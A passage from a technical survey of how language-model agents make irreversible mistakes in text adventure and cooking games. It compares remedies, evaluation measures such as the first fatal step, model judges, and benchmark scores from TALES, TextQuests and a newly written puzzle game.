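Here *ô*ₜ₊₁ is the predicted observation. *From Word to World* (2025) notes that text environments are only partly observable, so even a correct prediction may leave out what matters. In a cooking game, a world model might correctly predict the text "You fried the potato" but not that the meal is ruined.

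According to *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), an agent can use such a model either to simulate possible futures or to check a command it has already chosen. Checking takes less computation and could be enough to catch a wrong cut. In the earlier example of a game with six potentially fatal steps, an agent with a 10% error rate has a 53% chance of winning. A check that caught 80% of its errors would raise that chance to 89%, provided the agent chose correctly after each one.

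That calculation assumes that the check often catches the agent's mistakes. If the same language model chooses the actions and checks them, it may make the same mistake twice. A model that has lost track of the recipe would choose to fry the potato and then predict that frying it is fine. The check is more likely to help if it makes the model reread the recipe.

The table compares the main remedies. "In advance" covers whatever the agent needs before it starts to play.

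| Approach | Failures it can prevent or repair | What it needs in advance | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Admissible-action list | Misspelled commands, unmet preconditions | Software that reads the game's true state | The list includes ruinous commands |
| Solver with a hand-written domain file | Unmet preconditions, steps in the wrong order, wrong cuts | Correct rules and suitable sub-goals | The model records the house incorrectly |
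| PDDLego+ | Unmet preconditions, steps in the wrong order | Action names and parameters, specific error messages, a way to reset the game | The game accepts a ruinous command, or the model invents or forgets facts |
| Conservative planning | Commands that depend on wrong guesses | The rules and the goal | More model calls, outdated facts in the files |
| Aggressive planning | Long exploration | Reliable priors or common sense | The agent takes an irreversible step because of a wrong guess |
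| Lookahead in the game itself | Dead states within the search's range | Saved positions and time for many simulations | The consequences appear too late for the search to find them |
| Lookahead with a world model | Dead states that the model predicts correctly | A model that knows the game's rules | The prediction contains the same mistake as the choice |
| Rollback | Dead states, after the agent has entered them | Saved positions | The agent misjudges the cause, or the action had effects outside the game |

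## How the failures are measured and what current models score

Researchers have to count the games that irreversible mistakes ruined to find out whether a remedy works or whether newer models need one. Most published tests report only how many games an agent won or what share of the points it collected, and neither figure shows why an agent lost. By those measures, the best models of 2026 have nearly mastered the cooking games but do much worse in adventures written for people.

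### The measures

Write *S*ₜ for the points an agent has after *t* steps and *S*ₘₐₓ for the most it can earn.

- *Success* is 1 if the agent reaches the goal within the step budget and 0 if it does not. The success rate is the average over games.
- The *final score share* is *S*ₜ / *S*ₘₐₓ at the last step.
- The *best score share* is the largest value of *S*ₜ / *S*ₘₐₓ at any step.
- *Invalid actions per game* is the number of commands the game rejected.
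- The *first fatal step* is the first step at which the agent's action is ruinous.
- The *dead-state rate* is the share of games that have a first fatal step.
- The *recovery rate* is the share of mistakes that the agent puts right before going on to reach the goal.

A program can read success, points and rejected commands directly from the game's output. Finding the first fatal step also requires identifying the dead states, which is easy in Cooking World and hard in an adventure with silent dead states.

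An invented game shows how much the choice of measure matters. The recipe calls for a sliced apple and a potato that is chopped and grilled. The player earns one point for picking up each ingredient, one for each correct cut, and one each for grilling the potato, preparing the meal and eating it, which makes seven. The budget is 30 steps. The agent plays as follows:

1. It reads the cookbook.
2. It tries to slice the apple, and the game rejects the command because the agent is holding neither the apple nor a knife.
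3. It takes the apple (1 point).
4. It takes the knife.
5. It slices the apple (2 points).
6. It takes the potato (3 points).
7. It chops the potato (4 points).
8. It cooks the potato on the stove, which fries it, and the game is lost.

The table compares this run with two others. In one, the test software restarts the game after the loss, and the agent then plays without a mistake. That takes 11 more steps, including walking to a barbecue next door and back. In the other, a second agent has the information that it must not fry the potato but never finds the barbecue.

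| Measure | Game ends at the loss | Game restarts after the loss | Second agent runs out of steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steps used | 8 | 19 | 30 |
| Success | No | Yes | No |
| Best score share | 57% | 100% | 57% |
| Final score share | 57%, or 0% if a loss clears the score | 100% | 57% |
| Invalid actions | 1 | 1 | 9 |
| First fatal step | 8 | 8 | None |

The agent that ruined the potato and the one that kept looking for the right appliance have the same success and best score. If an agent ruins the potato and then restarts, neither measure reflects the mistake. Only the first fatal step correctly distinguishes the three runs.

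The dead-state rate can mislead too, because a weak agent that spends every game lost in the corridor would never ruin any food and so would have a rate of zero. It is fairer to divide the number of ruinous commands by the number of commands that process food, which gives one in three in the first run.

A recovery rate depends on which mistakes it includes. The agent in the first run corrected its rejected command but could not repair its mistake with the potato, so its recovery rate is 100% if only repairable mistakes count and 50% if both do. To address this, SecondChance checked whether each error was repairable before testing any model.

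### Restarts

If an agent wins a single attempt with probability *p* and has time for *m* independent attempts, its chance of winning at least once is

1 − (1 − *p*)ᵐ

In TALES, the suite of 122 text games, an agent has 100 commands per game. According to Microsoft, the easiest of the suite's ten cooking games takes 7 moves and the hardest takes 44. If every loss led to a restart, an agent could make 14 complete attempts at the easiest game. If it won 4% of single attempts, it would win at least once 44% of the time. In the hardest game it could make only two attempts and would win about 8% of the time. These figures assume that attempts are independent, but real ones aren't, since an agent may learn from a loss or repeat the same mistake.

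Cui and colleagues describe runs that continue after a death or a reset, and they report the best score reached at any point. Their averages combine first attempts with later ones. A high score in the longest cooking game is therefore better evidence of careful play than a high score in the shortest.

### Repaired commands and extra help

Some test software replaces a command that the game would reject with a similar one that it accepts. This reduces the number of invalid actions, but it can turn a harmless mistake into a fatal one. Suppose an agent standing next to the stove types `grill potato` in a game that has no `grill` command. A rejection would only use up one step. If the software substitutes `cook potato with stove`, that command fries the potato, and the agent loses because of a command it never gave. Unless the software records both commands, readers of the transcript can't tell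 that this happened.

Cui and colleagues pass each reply to the game exactly as the model wrote it, because repairs tailored to one model make comparisons unfair. But this can lower a model's score when its replies contain more than a command. Several Claude models released after Opus 4.6 often wrote a command and then kept going, inventing the game's reply, their own next command and sometimes an ending. They later treated these inventions as fact. In an audit of Claude Opus 4.8's Jericho games, 478 of 1,100 replies continued past the command in this way, and the model's average best score on matched games was 5.3%, compared with 38.9% when the problem was avoided.

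Having these models submit each command through a function call solved the problem, because it leaves no room for an imagined transcript. Claude Opus 4.6 scored about the same with and without the function call, so the call itself seems to help little. The 5.3% alone might have led a researcher to conclude that Opus 4.8 could not plan or keep track of a house.

Information in the prompt also changes scores. Cui and colleagues tested a small open model, Qwen3-8B, on the cooking games with the kinds of help that other benchmarks provide. The model scored 18% with the minimal prompt. A list of command patterns, which the game would have supplied in response to `help`, raised the score to 32%, and the list of admissible actions raised it to 39%. When a model scores high with a list of admissible actions, part of the score may therefore come from the list itself, as LOOKOUT showed for ALFWorld.

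### Model judges

When no program can detect a mistake, researchers often ask a language model to read the transcript and mark the first wrong step. *AgentProcessBench* (Fan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests how well this works, using human labels for 8,509 steps from 1,000 runs by agents that searched the web, called software functions or served simulated customers. The labelers gave a step +1 if it helped, 0 if it was neutral or exploratory, and −1 if it was wrong or harmful. Two people labeled each run independently, agreed on 89.1% of steps, and settled the rest by discussion.

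Annotators could consult labels from three language models, but these matched the final labels on only 66.9–72.1% of steps. When Fan and colleagues tested 20 models as judges, the models labeled steps correct too readily and had trouble telling exploration from error. A judge with that bias will tend to place the first error too late or miss it. In a cooking game, it might label "You fry the potato" as progress and mark a later step as the first error, when the game was already lost.

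The labels also follow an error-propagation rule. Once an agent makes a mistake, every later step that depends on it counts as wrong until the agent corrects it or moves on to an unrelated part of the task. The rule makes the labels more consistent, but the share of wrong steps then measures both how often mistakes happen and how long they last.

Fan and colleagues conclude from the many wrong steps in failed runs that failure comes from an accumulation of mistakes, not a single one. The rule for counting wrong steps undermines that conclusion, because it also counts the steps that follow an uncorrected mistake. In HotpotQA, their worst-affected set, whose questions require several lookups, failed runs averaged 5.2 steps, and 64.6% of those steps were wrong. One uncorrected mistake at the second of five steps would make 80% of the steps wrong.

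Stopping early also distorts the scores. The smallest model in the study, Qwen3-4B, completed the fewest tasks but had a relatively high share of correct steps, because it gave up on hard tasks before it could make many mistakes. Fan and colleagues therefore also score judges on whether they find the first error. A similar precaution in text games is to compare agents at the same point in the recipe.

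### Current scores in generated games

Cui and colleagues have run 76 configurations on TALES, each a model with a particular reasoning setting, playing each of the 122 games five times with 100 steps per run. The table shows the average best score share in each family of games for some of these configurations. Fable 5 played each game only once. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 played only the Jericho games, with reasoning at its maximum. The last row shows what a published solution earns in its first 100 steps.

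| Model | TextWorld cooking | TextWorldExpress | ALFWorld | ScienceWorld | Jericho |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 56.5% | 73.6% | 0.0% | 27.2% | 1.8% |
| GPT-4o | 83.6% | 80.6% | 56.7% | 61.4% | 5.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 95.5% | 81.6% | 75.0% | 82.3% | 9.6% |
| o3, medium effort | 100% | 91.9% | 88.3% | 93.0% | 15.7% |
| GPT-5.4, reasoning | 100% | 94.7% | 100% | 95.2% | 16.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, reasoning | 100% | 98.6% | 100% | 91.0% | 17.8% |
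| Claude Opus 5, reasoning | 100% | 96.8% | 100% | 95.0% | 22.2% |
| Claude Fable 5, reasoning | 100% | 100% | 100% | 93.3% | 22.8% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | – | – | – | – | 20.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | – | – | – | – | 24.9% |
| Published solution | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 58.2% |

Progress in the models explains only part of the gap between the TALES cooking scores and PDDLEGO's 4%. GPT-4o, the 2024 successor to GPT-4 Turbo, collected 83.6% of the cooking points, but it is unlikely to be that much better than its predecessor at following a recipe. The TALES scores are also higher because they include partial progress, use the highest score reached during the run, and allow 100 steps where PDDLEGO's easy games allowed 20. TextWorld's parser is also more lenient. The recipes vary in difficulty, and the easiest game has one ingredient and awards only three points, so it probably requires no cutting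 or heating.

TALES, however, gives models less information than PDDLEGO gave its direct agent, which had a description of the rules and a list of valid commands at every step. The models in TALES have neither, so extra help in the prompt cannot explain their higher scores.

The results for individual games are more informative than the averages. In the hardest cooking game, the player has to search 12 rooms for three ingredients, and the maximum score is 11 points.

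| Model | Average over ten cooking games | Hardest cooking game |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, reasoning | 91.5% | 14.5% |
| GPT-4.1 | 95.3% | 61.8% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 95.5% | 54.5% |
| Grok 4.3, reasoning | 96.4% | 63.6% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 97.3% | 72.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra, reasoning | 98.7% | 87.3% |
| GPT-5.1, reasoning | 99.5% | 94.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, reasoning | 100% | 100% |

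Claude 3.5 Sonnet's average score across the ten games was 95.5%, but it finished only 45 of its 50 runs, or 90%. It earned every point in nine games and stopped at 6 of the 11 points in all five runs of the hardest one. Qwen3.5-122B did worse in the hardest game than its average suggests, scoring fewer than two points per run.

The reported spread of scores for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.6 Terra is consistent with each model finishing the hardest game four times and failing once, with 8 points for GPT-5.1 and 4 for GPT-5.6 Terra in the failed run. If so, each model finished 49 of its 50 cooking runs.

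Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached 100% without reasoning first, giving one short command per turn. This is the clearest evidence that choosing actions one at a time does not by itself make a model ruin the meal. If lost games restarted, the model may have spoiled some ingredients in earlier attempts, but it still had to complete a 44-move solution without a fatal mistake in each of its five runs of the hardest game.

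Results are similar on TextWorldExpress, the simulator that PDDLEGO used. Fable 5 earned full marks in all 16 of the simulator's games, including versions of Cooking World and Coin Collector. The result comes from a single run with a large step budget, but the stricter parser evidently did not prevent success.

Some recent models do poorly. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, limited to 1,024 reasoning tokens per turn, earned 31.3% of the cooking points, and Claude Haiku 4.5 earned 35.5%. The 2024 findings about GPT-4 Turbo may still apply to today's small models and to those that reason only briefly.

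### The failures that TALES counts automatically

Cui and colleagues also wrote programs to detect two kinds of failure, which they call *Rule Learning* and *Situated Awareness*. In a Rule Learning failure, the agent repeats exactly the same command after the game has rejected it, or gets stuck in a loop despite the game's replies. A Situated Awareness failure occurs when the agent tries to use an object that never existed, has been used up, or is in a room the agent has left. The program finds these failures by replaying the run and comparing the command with the true state of the game.

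The best ten models averaged 4.4 to 9.5 such failures per game, while the median over all configurations was 32. Ranking by failures gave much the same order as ranking by score (rank correlation 0.87). One small model averaged 132.6 failures in games of at most 100 steps, so a single command can evidently count as more than one failure.

Neither program would detect a wrong cut. When the agent in the invented game fries its potato, the potato and the stove are both present, and the game accepts the command. Cui and colleagues classify such poor choices under *Strategic Action* and do not count them, because an apparently wasted step may be sensible exploration for an agent that does not yet know the game. That is a good reason to leave out most bad choices, but it does not apply to a command that makes the game unwinnable, which a program can identify without knowing what the agent knew.

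### Human-written adventures

Part of the gap between the cooking scores and the Jericho scores comes from the step cap. Many Jericho games take much longer than 100 steps, so even following a published solution earns only 58.2% of the points in that time (29.1% in *Zork*). Fable 5's 22.8% is about two fifths of that 58.2%. The solutions' scores are a lower limit on what is possible in 100 steps, because their writers were not trying to earn points early.

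The cap does not explain all the failures, because seven of the 54 games have published solutions that take 50 steps or fewer, and even the best models did not finish those games consistently. To see what the models were doing instead, Cui and colleagues compared the transcripts of five strong reasoning models with those of five non-reasoning ones.

| In Jericho, with 100 steps | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
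|---|---|---|
| Average best score | 10.0% | 16.2% |
| Games finished | 0.4% | 3.6% |
| Commands that drew a parser error | 9.7% | 6.9% |
| Runs with a repeated cycle of actions | 52.4% | 51.2% |
| Runs that gained points in the last 25 steps | 19.5% | 33.6% |

Invalid actions cannot account for much of the shortfall, since losing 7 to 10 commands out of 100 still leaves at least 90. Getting stuck in loops seems to matter more, and it happened in about half of the runs in each group. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for example, had 40 points in *Zork* by step 71, then spent its last 30 steps walking through familiar rooms and retrying actions that had failed.

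Most of the reasoning models are also newer, so the two groups differ in more than reasoning. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was tested both ways and scored 13.0% without reasoning and 12.5% with up to 1,024 reasoning tokens. A small amount of reasoning made no difference to its cooking score either.

More steps help only some models. When Cui and colleagues extended the budget to 300 steps for seven models, the largest gain in Jericho was 16.4 percentage points. Models that often repeated rejected commands in the easier games gained the least (rank correlation −0.82) and mostly used the extra steps to repeat more commands.

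The newest models make much better use of a long game. With 500 steps, GPT-6 Astra earned 66.9% of the Jericho points and Claude Opus 5.5 earned 57.0%, even without undo or restore. A published solution earns 95.8% in the same number of steps. In 29 of the 54 games, none of GPT-6 Astra's five runs reached the maximum score, and in 21 of those the published solution reaches it within 500 steps.

Memory of the games accounts for some of this success. At the first step of *Zork*, GPT-6 Astra's summary of its reasoning included the sentence "I know the classic walkthrough." Older models had also read about these games, but they began a remembered sequence and then fell into loops after a death or an unexpected event. GPT-6 Astra more often resumed the sequence and finished it. Cui and colleagues consider this ability the main difference between it and earlier models. If they are right, recovery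 has improved, but the scores do not show how well the model would recover in a game it had never read about.

### TextQuests

Agents in TextQuests can restore earlier positions, so an irreversible mistake does them little harm. Phan and colleagues measure *game progress*, the share of essential puzzles and milestones that the agent completes. They prefer this to the games' own points, which often reward exploration instead of advancing the story. They too count the highest value reached at any point in the run.

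Each model played the 25 Infocom games twice, once without help and once with the official InvisiClues hint booklets in its prompt. The booklets give graded and often cryptic hints, so the player still has to work out which hint applies and what to do. The results are from 2025.

| Model | Progress without clues | Progress with clues |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 37.8% | 71.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 33.9% | 68.0% |
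| Grok 4 | 31.2% | 61.4% |
| o3 | 30.9% | 60.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 23.2% | 60.6% |

The hints roughly doubled the progress of the best models and helped Gemini 2.5 Pro even more. The agents could undo any mistake in both settings, so much of their difficulty without hints must have come from not knowing how to solve the puzzles. Hints may also have kept the agents out of dead states they would not have recognized, so the whole increase cannot be attributed to better puzzle solving.

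The remaining failures often involved the agent's own history. In *Zork I*, models misremembered where they had dropped a matchbook. In *Wishbringer*, most could not climb back down a cliff, which only required reversing the directions they had just followed. The ability to restore an earlier state helps little if, because of such errors, the agent does not know which state it needs. Phan and colleagues also found that as the history grew, models became more likely to repeat earlier actions than to form new plans.

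These limits apply to models from 2025. Phan and colleagues stopped at 500 steps because longer runs brought little further progress, whereas GPT-6 Astra was still gaining points in Jericho well beyond 100 steps.

### A game that no model had read about

Testing models on a newly written game keeps them from relying on remembered solutions. In April 2026, a blogger built one with ten rooms, in which the player has to find three keys and unlock the exit. The central puzzle is a room with two openings that rotates when the player turns a crank two rooms away. A diagram beside the crank shows which way the openings face. The player has to turn the crank, walk back and see what has changed.

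*Text Adventure Benchmarks Revisited* (derekjames, June 2026) reports that models up to Claude Opus 4.8 failed at this puzzle. They assumed that the crank changed the exits of the room it was in, or that they had to fix the diagram. When they connected the crank with the rotating room, they usually misread which doorway had opened. Sometimes they got through by luck.

The models failed despite a lot of help from the program that ran the agent. It kept a map and a record of past events, and required the model to state a hypothesis, predict an action's result and revise the hypothesis afterwards. In derekjames's view, the common difficulty was connecting an action with an effect that appears later and in another place.

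In August 2026, Claude Opus 5 became the first model to finish the game. It took 76 turns, compared with 48 for a perfect game. It tested two wrong ideas about the crank before it noticed the open passage. On another puzzle, which required a lantern and a magnifying glass, it formed three wrong hypotheses and wasted seven turns. It put the lantern down and almost left without it, then went back.

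This is a good example of recovery, but it is only one success, and the designer had adjusted the program the night before, so the result may be due to both the model and the program. The program also made the agent keep a map and test its beliefs, so it was not a plain direct agent. Nothing in the account of the winning run suggests that the mistakes were irreversible. The run shows that a model can now solve an unfamiliar puzzle by trial and error, but that method works poorly in a game with one-shot recipes.

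### Which losses irreversible steps can explain

ALFWorld has no dead states, so none of the failures there come from irreversible mistakes. Yet 26 of the 76 configurations in TALES won no ALFWorld games. One of them, GPT-4o-mini, earned 56.5% of the points in the cooking games, where mistakes can be fatal. The scores aren't strictly comparable, since ALFWorld gives no partial credit and its error messages are uninformative. Still, the ALFWorld results show that an agent can fail completely without making an irreversible mistake, as GPT-4o nearly did in BALROG's large version of Coin Collector.

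Weak models also differ from strong ones in more basic skills. TALES includes Simon Says, a game in which the player only has to repeat given commands in order. A model's average score in this game correlates at 0.79 with its overall TALES score. An agent must also follow instructions over many turns to use a recipe it read 30 steps earlier, so a weakness in this skill could lead it to cut ingredients incorrectly as well as make harmless mistakes.

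The best current models earn full marks in the cooking games, so whatever ruined GPT-4 Turbo's meals does not stop them from finishing the same kind of recipe. The scores do not show whether these models ever ruin an ingredient on a first attempt, which would matter where no restart is possible. They also do not show why Claude 3.5 Sonnet stopped at 6 of 11 points. It could have made a wrong cut or spent its steps looking for the third ingredient.

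The best models score between 91% and 96% on ScienceWorld. These scores are harder to interpret because the missing points could come from a fatal choice, a spoiled experiment that the agent did not reset, or an experiment that took too long.

In Jericho, more than 96% of the runs in the transcript comparison ended unfinished at the step cap. Some of those games may have become unwinnable long before, as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy* does when the player fails to feed the dog, but the record would show only that the run reached the cap. Silent dead states could therefore account for a large share of the Jericho losses or for hardly any.

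For the cooking games, existing data could show how often current models still make the mistake that PDDLEGO gave as the cause of the failures of 2024. Cui and colleagues have released 47,022 transcripts, and their software can replay a run command by command. TextWorld reports a loss as soon as the agent ruins an ingredient, so a program could find the first fatal step in every run without a human or model judge. The analysis would then compare runs that never lost with runs that won only after a loss.
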